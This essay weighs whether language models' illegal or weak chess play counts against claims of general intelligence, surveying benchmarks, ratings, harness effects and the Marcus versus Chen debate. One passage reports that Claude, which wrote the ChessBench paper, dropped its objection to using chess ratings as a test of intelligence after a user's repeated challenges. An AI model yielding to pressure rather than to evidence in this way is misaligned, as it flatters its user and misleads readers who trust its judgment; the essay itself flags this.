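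Several readers defended ChatGPT by pointing out that it is not a chess engine. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, made a similar point to Hong, saying that chess is a search problem, whereas language models predict the next word. This may well explain the defeat, but it does not support the claim that ChatGPT is generally intelligent, because a general system is supposed to cope with tasks that its designers did not have in mind. Anyone who excuses each failure because the system was not built for that task is judging it as a narrow system.

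### If a general intelligence must do every task

We can test the universal version by applying it to a person. A judge who never learned chess cannot play it, but is generally intelligent if anyone is. So either a general intelligence need not do every task in the set, or chess is not in the set.

A critic could answer that the judge could learn to play. This changes the third premise from "cannot play" to "cannot learn to play", and much of the argument on Slashdot was about which of these ChatGPT's defeat showed. One reader pointed out that a random person might not know the rules. Another replied that a day with a chess teacher would fix that, whereas ChatGPT had been exposed to the internet's chess discussions for years. Nobody in the thread had tested whether ChatGPT could learn to play. But if a model still breaks the rules after extensive practice with feedback, it can't be defended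 by comparing it with a person who never learned them.

The comparison with people also depends on whether the model plays badly or fails to follow the rules. *ChessBench*, a 2026 paper on language models' chess, cites an analysis by Burgoyne and colleagues that found an average correlation of about 0.24 between people's chess skill and their cognitive ability. At that correlation, differences in cognitive ability would account for only about 6% of the variation in chess skill, so a weak game gives little reason to infer much about a person. However, the correlation concerns how well people play, so it is not a basis for judging someone who has studied the rules for years and still cannot follow them.

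The universal version also gives critics too much freedom. Aguilera Briones warns that people who claim that AGI has been achieved can change the set of tasks after seeing the results, but critics can do the same. If one failure is enough to rule out general intelligence and a critic may add any task, no system or person will ever qualify.

### If most tasks are enough

The threshold version avoids this by allowing some failures, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's fourth level of generality does. To show that a system falls short, a critic then has to find many failures or show that it fails a large share of the tasks.

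A short list of failures does not rule out general intelligence. Mind Matters' *AGI Is Not Already Here. LLMs Are Still Not Even Intelligent* describes several tests of OpenAI's model o1 in January 2025. One used a supposed chess variant in which bishops and knights swap starting squares and moves, so that only the look of the pieces changes. Hofstadter suggested also recarving these pieces to look like each other, which restores ordinary chess. The model produced 1,406 words of strategy advice without noticing that the game was effectively unchanged. It also gave the answer to a well-known puzzle about three doors when the question had only two, and discussed whether rotating a noughts-and-crosses grid to the left or to the right would make the game harder. The article concludes, "AGI is not here yet."

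These are better tests than a match against the Atari, because they require hardly any skill at chess. But the testers were looking for failures, and the article does not report how many other questions o1 answered correctly. If a system succeeds at 99% of all tasks, a critic who tries 100 tasks at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.99^100), and one who tries 500 has a more than 99% chance. We therefore learn very little from a failure unless we also know how many tasks the critic tried.

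Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a standard close to this. According to The Hans India's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he said that an average person should not be able to easily find "a trivial flaw in the system". His example was a Gemini model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad but could still fail at simple games. Researchers call this combination of impressive abilities and basic blunders "jagged intelligence" (Bhatia, 2026, *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*). Hassabis's standard allows a system to have flaws as long as they are hard to find. A critic trying random tasks would need about 100 attempts on average to find a flaw in a system that succeeds 99% of the time, and about 10,000 if it succeeds 99.99% of the time. A critic who knows where such systems tend to fail would need far fewer.

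The charge of selective searching applies less to chess than to the recarved bishops, because researchers chose chess as a test decades before language models existed. The results people hear about are still somewhat selective, since a report that ChatGPT had beaten a beginner-level program from 1979 would have attracted much less attention than the report that it lost.

The threshold version also makes one failure look minor even when its cause affects other tasks. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a pass mark of 90, and 15 of the tasks, including chess, require state tracking. Failing at chess loses a system only one point, but a system that cannot track state will lose 15 points and fail the test.

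### If the failure reveals a missing ability

Caruso made an argument of this kind. When some people objected that he was comparing apples and oranges, he asked whether losing track of the board was any different from forgetting crucial context in a conversation (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT lost badly to Atari's 1979 Video Chess engine*).

Gary Marcus developed the idea in a June 2025 essay, *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. He argues that language models lack world models, which he describes as stable internal records of the things in some part of the world, updated as those things change. A chess program, for example, keeps a record of which piece stands on which square. Marcus says language models play the opening reasonably well because their training data contains the same moves many times. By the middle of the game, the position is usually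 one that nobody has recorded, so the models have nothing to copy, and their moves get worse and are sometimes illegal.

Marcus's best example is that ChatGPT broke a rule it could state correctly. When he asked whether a queen can jump over a knight, ChatGPT answered no and explained why. But in a game that a reader sent him, it made that move. A person who doesn't know the rules might make the same move, but couldn't explain why it was illegal. So ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the mistake well, and the comparison with people who never learned chess does not apply.

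Marcus calls learning the rules of chess "table stakes for AGI", meaning the minimum a system needs to be a candidate. Taken alone, this is close to the universal version. He supports it with a test proposed by Peter Voss, who helped coin the term AGI, in which a system has to learn ordinary office jobs as quickly as a person would. But a system could pass that test without ever learning chess. Marcus is more persuasive when he claims that the weakness behind illegal moves also appears elsewhere. He mentions a newspaper's summer reading list with invented book titles, an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop at a loss, and a game of noughts and crosses in which the model Grok played on after Marcus had won.

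These examples do not establish a common cause. An invented book title may come from poor recall of facts rather than from failing to keep a record up to date, and a shop can lose money for many reasons. Even when making illegal moves, a model might lose track of the pieces, or it might track them correctly but make a mistake about where they can go. PC Gamer quotes Caruso as saying that ChatGPT sometimes tried to move captured pieces even on turns when it otherwise had an accurate view of the board.

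*Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), posted on a York University website in July 2026, makes the argument in a different way. According to the post, language models should excel at chess because it is a limited domain with fixed rules, is less complex than the real world, and appears often in the training data, but they do not reach the level of a competent human. If they fail under these favourable conditions, they would presumably do worse in messier ones.

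That last step assumes that what is simple for people is also simple for language models. Moravec's paradox is one reason to doubt this, and the Gemini model that Hassabis described is a counterexample. Failure at chess therefore does not show that a model will fail at everything harder, though it may show that the model will fail at other tasks that require the same ability.

*ChessBench*, which accompanies the post, argues that this does happen. It compares illegal moves with the errors that build up in long physics and chemistry calculations, and suggests that chess only makes the problem easier to see, but it gives no measurements from either field. Its main evidence is that a model makes far fewer illegal moves when given a list of the legal ones. The paper concedes that this does not show whether the model loses track of the position or cannot work out which moves it allows.

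Claude wrote both the paper and the post's summary. It first objected that a chess rating is a poor guide to general intelligence, but dropped the objection after the post's author repeatedly challenged it. A chatbot's agreement after prolonged pressure adds little to the argument, although the post presents Claude's change of position as a concession to evidence and reason.

Researchers could test the evidential version more directly with tasks unrelated to chess. For instance, they could describe objects being moved between rooms and ask a model where each one ended up. If the models that make the most illegal moves also misplace the most objects, and if training that fixes one problem also reduces the other, a shared weakness becomes a much more likely explanation.

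### The case that AI already has human-level intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the San Diego scholars Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that AGI has arrived and reject the idea that a few failures could rule it out. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Johnson reports that they don't demand more because few people have perfect knowledge even of their own specialities, and no individual can do every cognitive task. The lead author, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

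They also describe three tiers of evidence rather than relying on one decisive test. The lowest tier covers basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The middle tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. In their view, leading language models had reached the lower two tiers by early 2026, and few people ever reach the highest.

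This reply is strong against the universal version but weaker against Marcus. Chen and colleagues do address the objection that language models lack world models. According to a commenter on Daily Nous who quotes them, they answer that having one requires "only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". This standard is less demanding than Marcus's definition, but playing legal chess constantly requires such predictions. In one of Marcus's examples, OpenAI's model o3 tried to capture with a pawn that was shielding its own king from the enemy queen. To see that the move is illegal, a player has to predict what the queen would attack if the pawn moved. Chen and colleagues could still answer that people also make wrong predictions, and that a few mistakes in one game do not cancel out good predictions about many other subjects.

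They also write that a chess master who takes ten years to reach a certain level is just as good a player as one who reaches it in a year. That is true, but it applies only to a system that eventually reaches that level.

Some of their critics think that the same behaviour can mean different things in a person and a machine. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, argued that people should interpret behaviour using everything they know about how it came about. A quick look is enough to identify fruit in a grocery store, but not if you know that people have been making convincing imitations. Maudlin was explaining why a machine's successes should impress us less than a person's, but his point also applies to failures. When a club player moves a pawn that was shielding the king from check, we assume a lapse of attention, because we know from long experience that people who learn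 the rules can follow them. We can't assume the same about a language model without evidence.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that strong benchmark results are not enough, because general intelligence also requires resistance to systematic failure. They cite a study in which people and language models often agreed when rating the reliability of news sources. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident ratings. By this standard, an isolated illegal chess move would hardly matter, but repeated illegal moves in many different positions would be a serious problem.

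### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a failure should change someone's mind. It compares how likely the failure would be if the system were generally intelligent with how likely it would be otherwise. The numbers here are only illustrative.

Suppose that an observer gives even odds that a system is generally intelligent. The system then keeps making illegal moves, although it can state the rules. The observer thinks that this would happen with probability 0.05 if the system were general and 0.6 if it were not. The probability that it is general is now

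(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.025 / 0.325, or about 0.08.

Losing to Stockfish is almost certain in either case, so a loss does not change the odds. The table shows the same calculation under other assumptions, each time starting from even odds.

| What happened | Probability if general | Probability if not general | Probability of generality afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated illegal moves | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
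| The same, if general systems often have such gaps | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| The same, if a general system can never fail in this way | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Loss to a beginner-level program | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Loss to Stockfish | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

The first three rows describe the same behaviour and differ only in how often a general intelligence would show it. Supporters of the universal version put that probability at zero. Marcus would presumably put it very low, and Chen and colleagues would put it much higher. They could therefore agree about every move in a game and still reach different conclusions.

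The result also depends on how confident someone was to begin with. Someone who was 90% confident that the system was general would drop to about 43% after the illegal moves in the first row, rather than to 8%.

A failure found through a long search is much weaker evidence against generality. Suppose a general system succeeds at 99% of tasks and a non-general one at 80%. If a critic tests a system on 500 random tasks and reports only that it failed at least one, an observer who started at even odds should stay almost exactly there, because either system was nearly certain to fail at least once. The number of failures would be far more informative, since the critic should expect about 5 from the general system and about 100 from the other.

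The observer also has to count successes. If the same system solves a set of unfamiliar research problems, and a general system is ten times as likely to do this as one that is not general, the probability that the system is general rises from 0.08 to about 0.45. This assumes that the two results are independent once we know whether the system is general. Repeated illegal moves are not independent in this way. If they all come from one weakness, the observer learns little from the twentieth after seeing the first few, and would learn more from a failure on a task without a chessboard.

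## How well language models play chess and what their mistakes show

In 2024, language models could not beat an opponent that picked its moves at random. *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, an early page of results from the LLM Chess benchmark, reports 30 games for each model and no wins, even though the models could ask for a list of legal moves on every turn. Most of their draws came when a game reached the 200-move limit. The page concluded that language models could move the pieces but could not "progress towards a victory".

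By October 2026, a general language model had reached 2201 on Lichess's rating scale, where the median player is close to 1500. But less than three months earlier, the same model had received a rating of 1149 in a different test. A rating depends on the opponents, the information the harness gives the model and what happens after an illegal move, all of which vary between tests.

### Random opponents and weak engines

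*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, December 2025) extended the benchmark to more than 50 models. On each turn, a model can ask to see the board, ask for the legal moves or make a move. It does not see the earlier moves. It has three attempts at each step and ten steps per turn, and it loses the game if it runs out of either.

The results depended mostly on whether developers had trained a model to reason at length before answering. More than ten models lost every game. Among the rest, the 15 reasoning models won an average of 45.4% of their games against the random player, and the 29 others won 0.7%. The reasoning models lost 24.4% of their games because they failed to follow the instructions, and the others lost 71.9% for the same reason. These failures include replies in the wrong format as well as illegal moves. OpenAI's o3, at medium reasoning effort, won all 30 of its games.

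Qwen2.5-Max, a non-reasoning model, drew 29 games and lost one. Its games lasted 197 half-moves (moves by one side) on average, close to the limit of 200. It could finish a game without breaking the rules but never checkmated its opponent, which played without a plan.

Kolasani and colleagues then matched a few of the best models against Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength. Its weakest level corresponds to a rating of about 250 on Chess.com, and each further level adds 125 points. At low reasoning effort, o3 reached a rating of 758, slightly above the Chess.com average but far below master level.

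They also used Stockfish to judge individual moves. Stockfish evaluates a position in hundredths of a pawn, and a formula from Lichess converts this into a chance of winning:

chance of winning = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × evaluation))

An advantage of three pawns, or 300 centipawns, gives a player a 75% chance of winning. A move that loses this advantage lowers the chance by 25 percentage points. That counts as a mistake, because a mistake is a drop of at least 20 points and a blunder is a drop of at least 30. When a player's lead falls from nine pawns to six, the chance drops only from about 96% to 90%, which is too little to count as any kind of error. By this measure, o4-mini blundered on 11.2% of its moves at low reasoning effort and on 4.2% at medium effort. GPT-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model, blundered on 31.3%.

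*ChessArena* (2026) tested thirteen models in more than 800 games. None of them beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates human amateurs, and some lost to a player that chose its moves at random. A small model that the researchers had trained further on chess played almost as well as much larger reasoning models, which suggests that some of the weakness came from a lack of suitable training. The paper's first version dates from September 2025, so its results describe models from that year or earlier.

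### Games between language models

McShane (2025) covered a tournament between language models in *LLM chess*, published in The Spectator in August. McShane called the quality of play "woeful", but noted that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. Almost all the games began with the Sicilian Defence, presumably because people write about it so much.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) reported a much larger competition among eleven of the leading models of February 2026. Each pair played 40 games, 20 with each colour, for a total of 2,200. The models had no tools and no list of legal moves. After an illegal move, the harness reported only that the move was illegal and requested another. A model that failed four times in a row lost the game.

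On each turn, the model received all the moves so far and the current position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which describes the board one row at a time. In an example from the paper, the fourth row is 1p3r2, meaning one empty square, a black pawn, three empty squares, a black rook and two empty squares. The only other pieces on the board are the two kings, and Black can give checkmate by moving the rook to the last square of that row. A person who sees the board may find this move at once, but a model has to work out from a string of letters and digits where the pieces stand and which squares they attack.

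| Model | Rating | 95% range | Retries per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | 1217 to 1428 | Under 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | 1205 to 1405 | Under 0.2 |
| o3 | 1009 | 928 to 1107 | About 0.5 to 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 849 to 1018 | Usually well under 1 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 701 to 868 | About 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | 50 to 211 | More than 5, often more than 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | None | More than 5, often more than 10 |

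The organisers set the rating of the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, to 0, so only the differences between ratings are meaningful. For example, Gemini 3 Pro is rated 316 points above o3, which implies that o3 would score about 14% against Gemini.

Retries include badly formatted moves as well as illegal ones. Stronger models tended to need fewer retries, but GPT-5.2 needed fewer than o3 and had a slightly lower rating, although their rating ranges overlap. Among models that needed many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half of the game. One frequent error was proposing a move that left the king in check. The quality of the models' legal moves, as judged by Stockfish, was also about equal in the opening and differed more in the middle of the game.

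Ten of these models also played poker, and success at chess did not carry over. GPT-5.2 won the most, while Gemini 3 Pro lost money. Claude Opus 4.5 played fairly well, finishing fourth, despite a chess rating of just 236.

### One model, rated at 1149 and 2201

The lower rating of Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from *ChessBench*, which gives results from the benchmark of the same name as of July 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro was first, followed by GPT-5.5 at 1119 and Gemini 3.6 Flash at 1100. The benchmark also measures legal play with a score called coherence:

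coherence = (share of moves that are legal) × (share of games with no illegal move)

GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence score, 0.915, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.810. Neither of the two shares that make up the score can exceed 1, so at most 19% of Gemini's games contained an illegal move.

The higher rating comes from *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026), which compared general models with its own chess model, QUEEN. The paper rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 and GPT-5.6 Luna at 1822. Each model played four games against each of eight engines rated from 1978 to 2865. In April 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1869 on another chess leaderboard, between the higher and lower ratings.

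Chance cannot explain a difference of more than 1,000 points. A player rated 2201 should score about 10 points out of 32 against the eight engines, and one rated 2071 should score between 7 and 8. With so few games, the margin of error is about 175 points either way, by the formula that Kolasani and colleagues use. So we can't be confident that Gemini 3.1 Pro is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, but even the bottom of Gemini's range is far above 1149.

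Part of the difference may come from the scales. Bhaskar and colleagues tied their ratings to Lichess by using engines of known strength there. Lichess ratings tend to be higher than FIDE's, and the median grandmaster has a Lichess rating of 2730 at blitz, a fast form of chess. On that scale, 2201 is well below the median of 2470 for FIDE Masters, a title two ranks below grandmaster. The *ChessBench* paper compares its ratings with FIDE's but acknowledges that the two may not be interchangeable.

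The models may also have done more reasoning in one test than in the other. Bhaskar and colleagues set all the general models to high reasoning effort, and a game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15. In LLM Chess, raising the effort from low to high improved scores against the random player by up to 20 percentage points. Running several copies of o4-mini in parallel, with another copy choosing among their suggestions, helped less consistently. Three copies did better than one at medium effort, but five did slightly worse than three.

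The prompt may have helped too. Bhaskar and colleagues asked each model to analyse the position in detail, compare candidate moves and write out the best line of play before answering. They also supplied the current position in FEN and started every game from one of two common openings, after each side had made two moves. The *ChessBench* paper doesn't specify its prompt, reasoning effort or opponents.

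### How the penalty for illegal moves affects a rating

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of proposing an illegal move each turn and makes 40 moves in a game. If one illegal move loses the game, the model forfeits 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%, of its games. If it gets three retries per move, it forfeits only when all four attempts at a move are illegal, which would happen in about one game in 156,000 if the attempts were independent. They are not, because a model that has misread the position may well misread it again, but retries can still turn a player that forfeits most of its games into one that hardly ever does.

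How much forfeits lower a player's rating also depends on the opponent. If a player forfeits 19% of its games, the highest rate consistent with Gemini 3.1 Pro's coherence, its score against equal opponents falls from 50% to 40.5%, which lowers its rating by about 67 points. Against much weaker opponents, its rating falls much further, because it can't score more than 81% however well it plays its legal moves. An 81% score corresponds to a lead of 252 points, so against engines rated 900 the player could never get a rating above about 1150.

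The same forfeits would lower a 2201-rated player's rating by only about 90 points against the engines that Bhaskar and colleagues chose, because the player would lose most of those games anyway. A strict rule on illegal moves combined with weak opponents could produce a rating near 1150 for a model that does much better elsewhere. This is only a possible explanation, because the *ChessBench* paper does not name the opponents or state how many retries a model gets. Bhaskar and colleagues also give no rule for illegal moves in their description of their matches.

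Researchers could find out how much each factor matters by running Gemini 3.1 Pro against the same set of engines and changing only the reasoning effort, then only the prompt, then only the number of retries. The table shows how many conditions differ between the main tests.

| Test | Opponents | Help with legal moves | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolasani and colleagues, December 2025 | A random player, then the engine Dragon | List on request, three attempts | o3 at low effort: 758 on Chess.com's scale |
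| *ChessBench*, July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 1149 on its own scale |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, September 2026 | Other language models | No list, three retries | Gemini 3 Pro: 1325, with the weakest model at 0 |
| Bhaskar and colleagues, October 2026 | Eight engines | No list | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 2201 on Lichess's scale |

### Why models make illegal moves

The *ChessBench* paper attributes both the illegal moves and the low ratings to language models' failure to maintain an internal record of the board, but its own figures do not fit this well. If losing track of the board were the main limit, the models with the most legal play should have the highest ratings. GPT-5.4 ranked first for coherence but fourth by rating, with 1029, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third for coherence and first by rating. The ratings evidently also depend a good deal on how well a model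 chooses its moves.

A model can have a low coherence score even if its errors are rare, because small error rates add up over a long game, as they do in any task with many steps. If a model makes 40 moves per game and its errors are independent, a coherence of 0.810 corresponds to about one illegal move in 200. The paper sets the human standard at about 1.0 for anyone who knows the rules, but gives no measurements of people. FIDE penalizes illegal moves in its tournaments because people sometimes make them, though players with any experience rarely do.

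State tracking is also an incomplete explanation because some tests don't require a model to remember where the pieces are from one turn to the next. In Game Arena and in Bhaskar and colleagues' test, the model receives the exact position on every turn, and in LLM Chess it can request the position. The model can still misread the description of the board, read it correctly but work out the permitted moves wrongly, or lose track of the position while imagining future moves.

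Supplying the legal moves removes the second problem. According to *ChessBench*, a list of legal moves raised the share of legal moves by Anthropic's Claude Opus from 8% to 73%. A model with the list only needs to copy an entry, so the remaining 27% can't come from failing to work out the rules. Those failures may come from ignoring the instructions or using the wrong format. The 8% is too low to be typical of leading models. At that rate, four attempts would produce a legal move only 28% of the time, and most games would end on the first or second turn. The paper does not specify which version of Claude Opus it tested.

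Kolasani and colleagues varied the help more systematically. They had two reasoning models, both at low effort, play 30 games against the random player under each set of conditions. A win counted as 1 and a draw as one half.

| Condition | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: the model asks for the board and the legal moves | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Harness always shows the legal moves | 68.3% | 93.3% |
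| No legal moves available | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Board in FEN rather than as a diagram of symbols | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Harness shows everything and the model only has to move | 71.7% | 96.7% |

Grok 3 Mini did much worse without the legal moves, as one would expect if it had trouble working them out. o4-mini did worst in the standard condition, where it had to ask for the list, and better both when the harness always showed the list and when no list was available. With 30 games, a gap of 13 points could be chance, but o4-mini's gains of more than 20 points are harder to dismiss. Having to request information through a series of commands seems to have caused some of its failures, and the way the harness drew the board may have caused others, though neither has much to do with understanding chess.

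Questions about single positions can separate these causes better than whole games. *ChessQA* (2025) sorts such questions into five groups: the arrangement of the pieces, common patterns of attack, short tactics, the judgment of a position, and the meaning of written comments on it. It found weaknesses in all five among the models of 2025. Bhaskar and colleagues trained their own model on a similar set of questions, asking which pieces stand on a given row, which moves a given piece can make, and then the same things about the position after a further one to eight moves. If a general model answers the first two kinds of question correctly but fails when further moves are added, it can read the board and apply the rules but cannot reliably track how moves change the position.

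None of these ratings covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so they don't show how well the best language models played chess at the end of 2026. There is evidence that newer models are much better at state tracking. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the Astra series, played unfamiliar turn-based games by writing down each game's workings as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track the state and plan its actions. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

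*ChessBench* and Gary Marcus found this kind of record-keeping missing in older models. However, the harness behind GPT-6 Astra's best score preserved the model's reasoning between requests, whereas the harness in LLM Chess starts a new conversation for every move. A model that does well at ARC-AGI-3 might therefore still do badly in a chess test that doesn't preserve its reasoning between moves.

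### Memory or reasoning

A model could also choose good moves by recalling what people played in similar positions rather than calculating. McShane, like Marcus, suspected that this is why the models' openings made more sense than their later moves. The models made more errors later in Game Arena's games, which fits this explanation, but later positions differ in other ways. For instance, kings come under attack more often, and a player in check may have only two or three legal moves, so a careless choice is more likely to be illegal.

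Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried to make the models less dependent on familiar openings by starting each game from one of the 20 most popular positions on Lichess after one move by each side. The rankings hardly changed. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 1263 and Gemini 3 Pro second with 1253, and the rest stayed in the same order. This is only weak evidence that the models weren't relying on memory, because they had probably seen all of these positions many times.

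GPT-4o's results from 2024 and 2025 show how misleading a single test can be. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) gave several models the same 1,000 puzzles. GPT-4o solved 50.1%, for an estimated rating of 1790, and answered 12.7% with an illegal move. Claude 3 Opus solved 7.2% and answered 46.4% with an illegal move. But when Kolasani and colleagues had a later version of GPT-4o play 30 whole games against the random player, it won only one and drew 27. GPT-4o may have seen some of the puzzles, or very similar ones, during training. Puzzles are also easier in one respect, because the solver knows there is a strong move to find.

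Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests models on 100 puzzles that appear in no other source. To create them, a program plays the first six moves of a game at random and then has Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. It keeps positions in which a single move is best and Stockfish missed it, and discards most of those where the answer is an obvious capture. When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles.

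Five human players tried 20 puzzles each. The two highest scorers, with United States Chess Federation ratings of 2400 and 2035, solved 75%. The others, including one rated 2265, solved between 40% and 50%. Twenty puzzles are too few to rank people precisely, and these samples were somewhat harder for AI models than the full set. But since strong players also found the puzzles hard, a low score does not by itself indicate reliance on memory. To measure the effect of unfamiliarity, Epoch AI would need a second set of equally difficult puzzles from well-known games.

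Bhaskar and colleagues reported better results in October 2026, though they used an easier standard. They accepted any first move that lowered the chance of winning by less than 10 percentage points compared with Stockfish's move. Gemini 3.1 Pro met this standard in 82.5% of 1,000 Lichess puzzles and 89.0% of 1,000 ordinary positions from human games. When they required the whole predicted line to be free of mistakes, the figures fell to 66.9% and 63.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol was close behind. The positions came from public games and puzzles, so the models may have seen some of them. But producing a sound continuation is harder than remembering that a certain kind of move tends to work.

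The best evidence that language models do some reasoning in chess is that o4-mini played better when it thought longer. In LLM Chess, it found Stockfish's top move 10.8% of the time at low effort and 19.5% at medium effort, where it also blundered less than half as often. Its training was the same in both cases, so if it were only retrieving moves from games it had seen, extra thinking should have made little difference. It may have used the time for something simple, such as checking whether the opponent could capture a piece, but that is still a form of reasoning about the position.

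A cleaner test would make a position less familiar without changing its difficulty. Reflecting the board from left to right does exactly this, provided neither side can still castle. Each piece moves as before, the best move is the mirror image of the original one, and an engine would give both positions the same evaluation. But kings that usually end up on the right side of the board now stand on the left, and the position and its best move are written differently, so a memorised answer would be wrong.

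If a model found the best move in 80% of well-known positions and in 78% of their mirror images, it would be hard to argue that it mostly recalls answers. If it found the best move in only 40% of the mirror images, memory would be the natural explanation for the gap. Other comparisons would help to confirm either result.

| Change | Expected result if the model mainly recalls moves | Expected result if the model mainly calculates |
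|---|---|---|
| Reflect the board | Large fall | Little or no fall |
| Allow more reasoning | Little gain | Clear gain |
| Choose positions that need a longer calculation, equally familiar | Little fall | Clear fall |
| Choose rarer positions, equally difficult | Large fall | Little or no fall |

Most models would probably combine memory and reasoning, as people do. A grandmaster recognises thousands of patterns and uses them to decide which moves to calculate. A language model might likewise have learned that a king behind unmoved pawns is usually safe, without memorising any particular game. It could apply that knowledge to a mirrored board only if it had learned it in a general form, rather than tied to particular squares. The test would therefore show how general the model's chess knowledge is, even if it could not cleanly separate memory from reasoning.

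## Whether tools and added chess engines count

A language model that loses to club players will beat the world champion once someone connects it to Stockfish. If a criterion for AGI requires the system to play chess, the result depends on whether "the system" includes Stockfish. There are several cases between a bare model and one with an engine attached, and a win is evidence of something different about the model in each.

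Even a model tested alone needs a harness to send it the position and read its answer. Bhaskar and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro this way and rated it at 2201. The model chose every move itself, so the rating describes its own play, at least under those conditions.

### Notes and retained reasoning

The harness also determines what a model remembers from one move to the next. This may not matter much in chess, since the current position contains nearly everything a player needs to choose a move. A model that forgets its earlier thinking loses its plans, but it can make new ones. In ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, a model that forgets also loses whatever it had worked out about the rules.

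OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how two harness settings affected GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but it reasonably argues that its products use these settings and that it trains its models to work with them.

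ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on a set of unpublished games. The standard harness carries forward the notes that the model saves. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
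| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting and largest at low effort. The adapter helped greatly even at the "none" setting, where there should be little or no reasoning to preserve, so how it manages the conversation probably matters too.

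ARC Prize will report both kinds of score, which it treats as measuring different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark under those conditions. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize regards Astra as meaningful progress but does not claim that it is AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

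OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the same model scores very differently with different software around it. That is a good reason to publish both scores, but the headline goes too far. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games and chooses no actions. It lets the model keep its earlier work, much as the human testers could remember what they were thinking a minute before. The standard harness is still useful because it tests whether a model can decide what is worth writing down.

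### Programs that the model writes

A model can also write a program to choose its moves. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) compares this approach with choosing moves directly in Connect Four. A language model wrote a simulator of the game from the rules and some sample games. A standard search program then used the simulator to try out lines of play, and it beat the same model choosing moves directly by 29 games to 1, a gap of about 585 Elo points. But the researchers supplied the search program, so the result is only partly due to the model.

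Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, have written whole chess engines. In September 2025 a member of a computer chess forum reported building one with an AI coding tool, adding and testing one feature at a time. The engine reportedly played at around 2400 on the scale of the engine rating list CCRL (silentshark, 2025, *Rexigon chess*).

In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) studied 34 chess engines that agents wrote in 17 programming languages between February and April 2026. Acher made general requests, such as asking for a higher Elo rating, and reported errors, but suggested no chess-programming methods. The best engine, written in Java, reached an Elo rating of 2096 ± 132 against opponents with independent ratings. The median engine was rated between 1400 and 1700. The typical cost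 was about $40 for an ordinary programming language.

The agents also tested their work without being told to. In 26 of the 34 projects, they set up a check that counts every sequence of legal moves of a fixed length and compares the total with a published figure. For example, the starting position allows 20 first moves, and 400 sequences in which each side moves once. An engine that passes this check for longer sequences almost certainly applies the rules correctly. A model that loses track of the pieces in its own games could therefore write a program that tracks them correctly.

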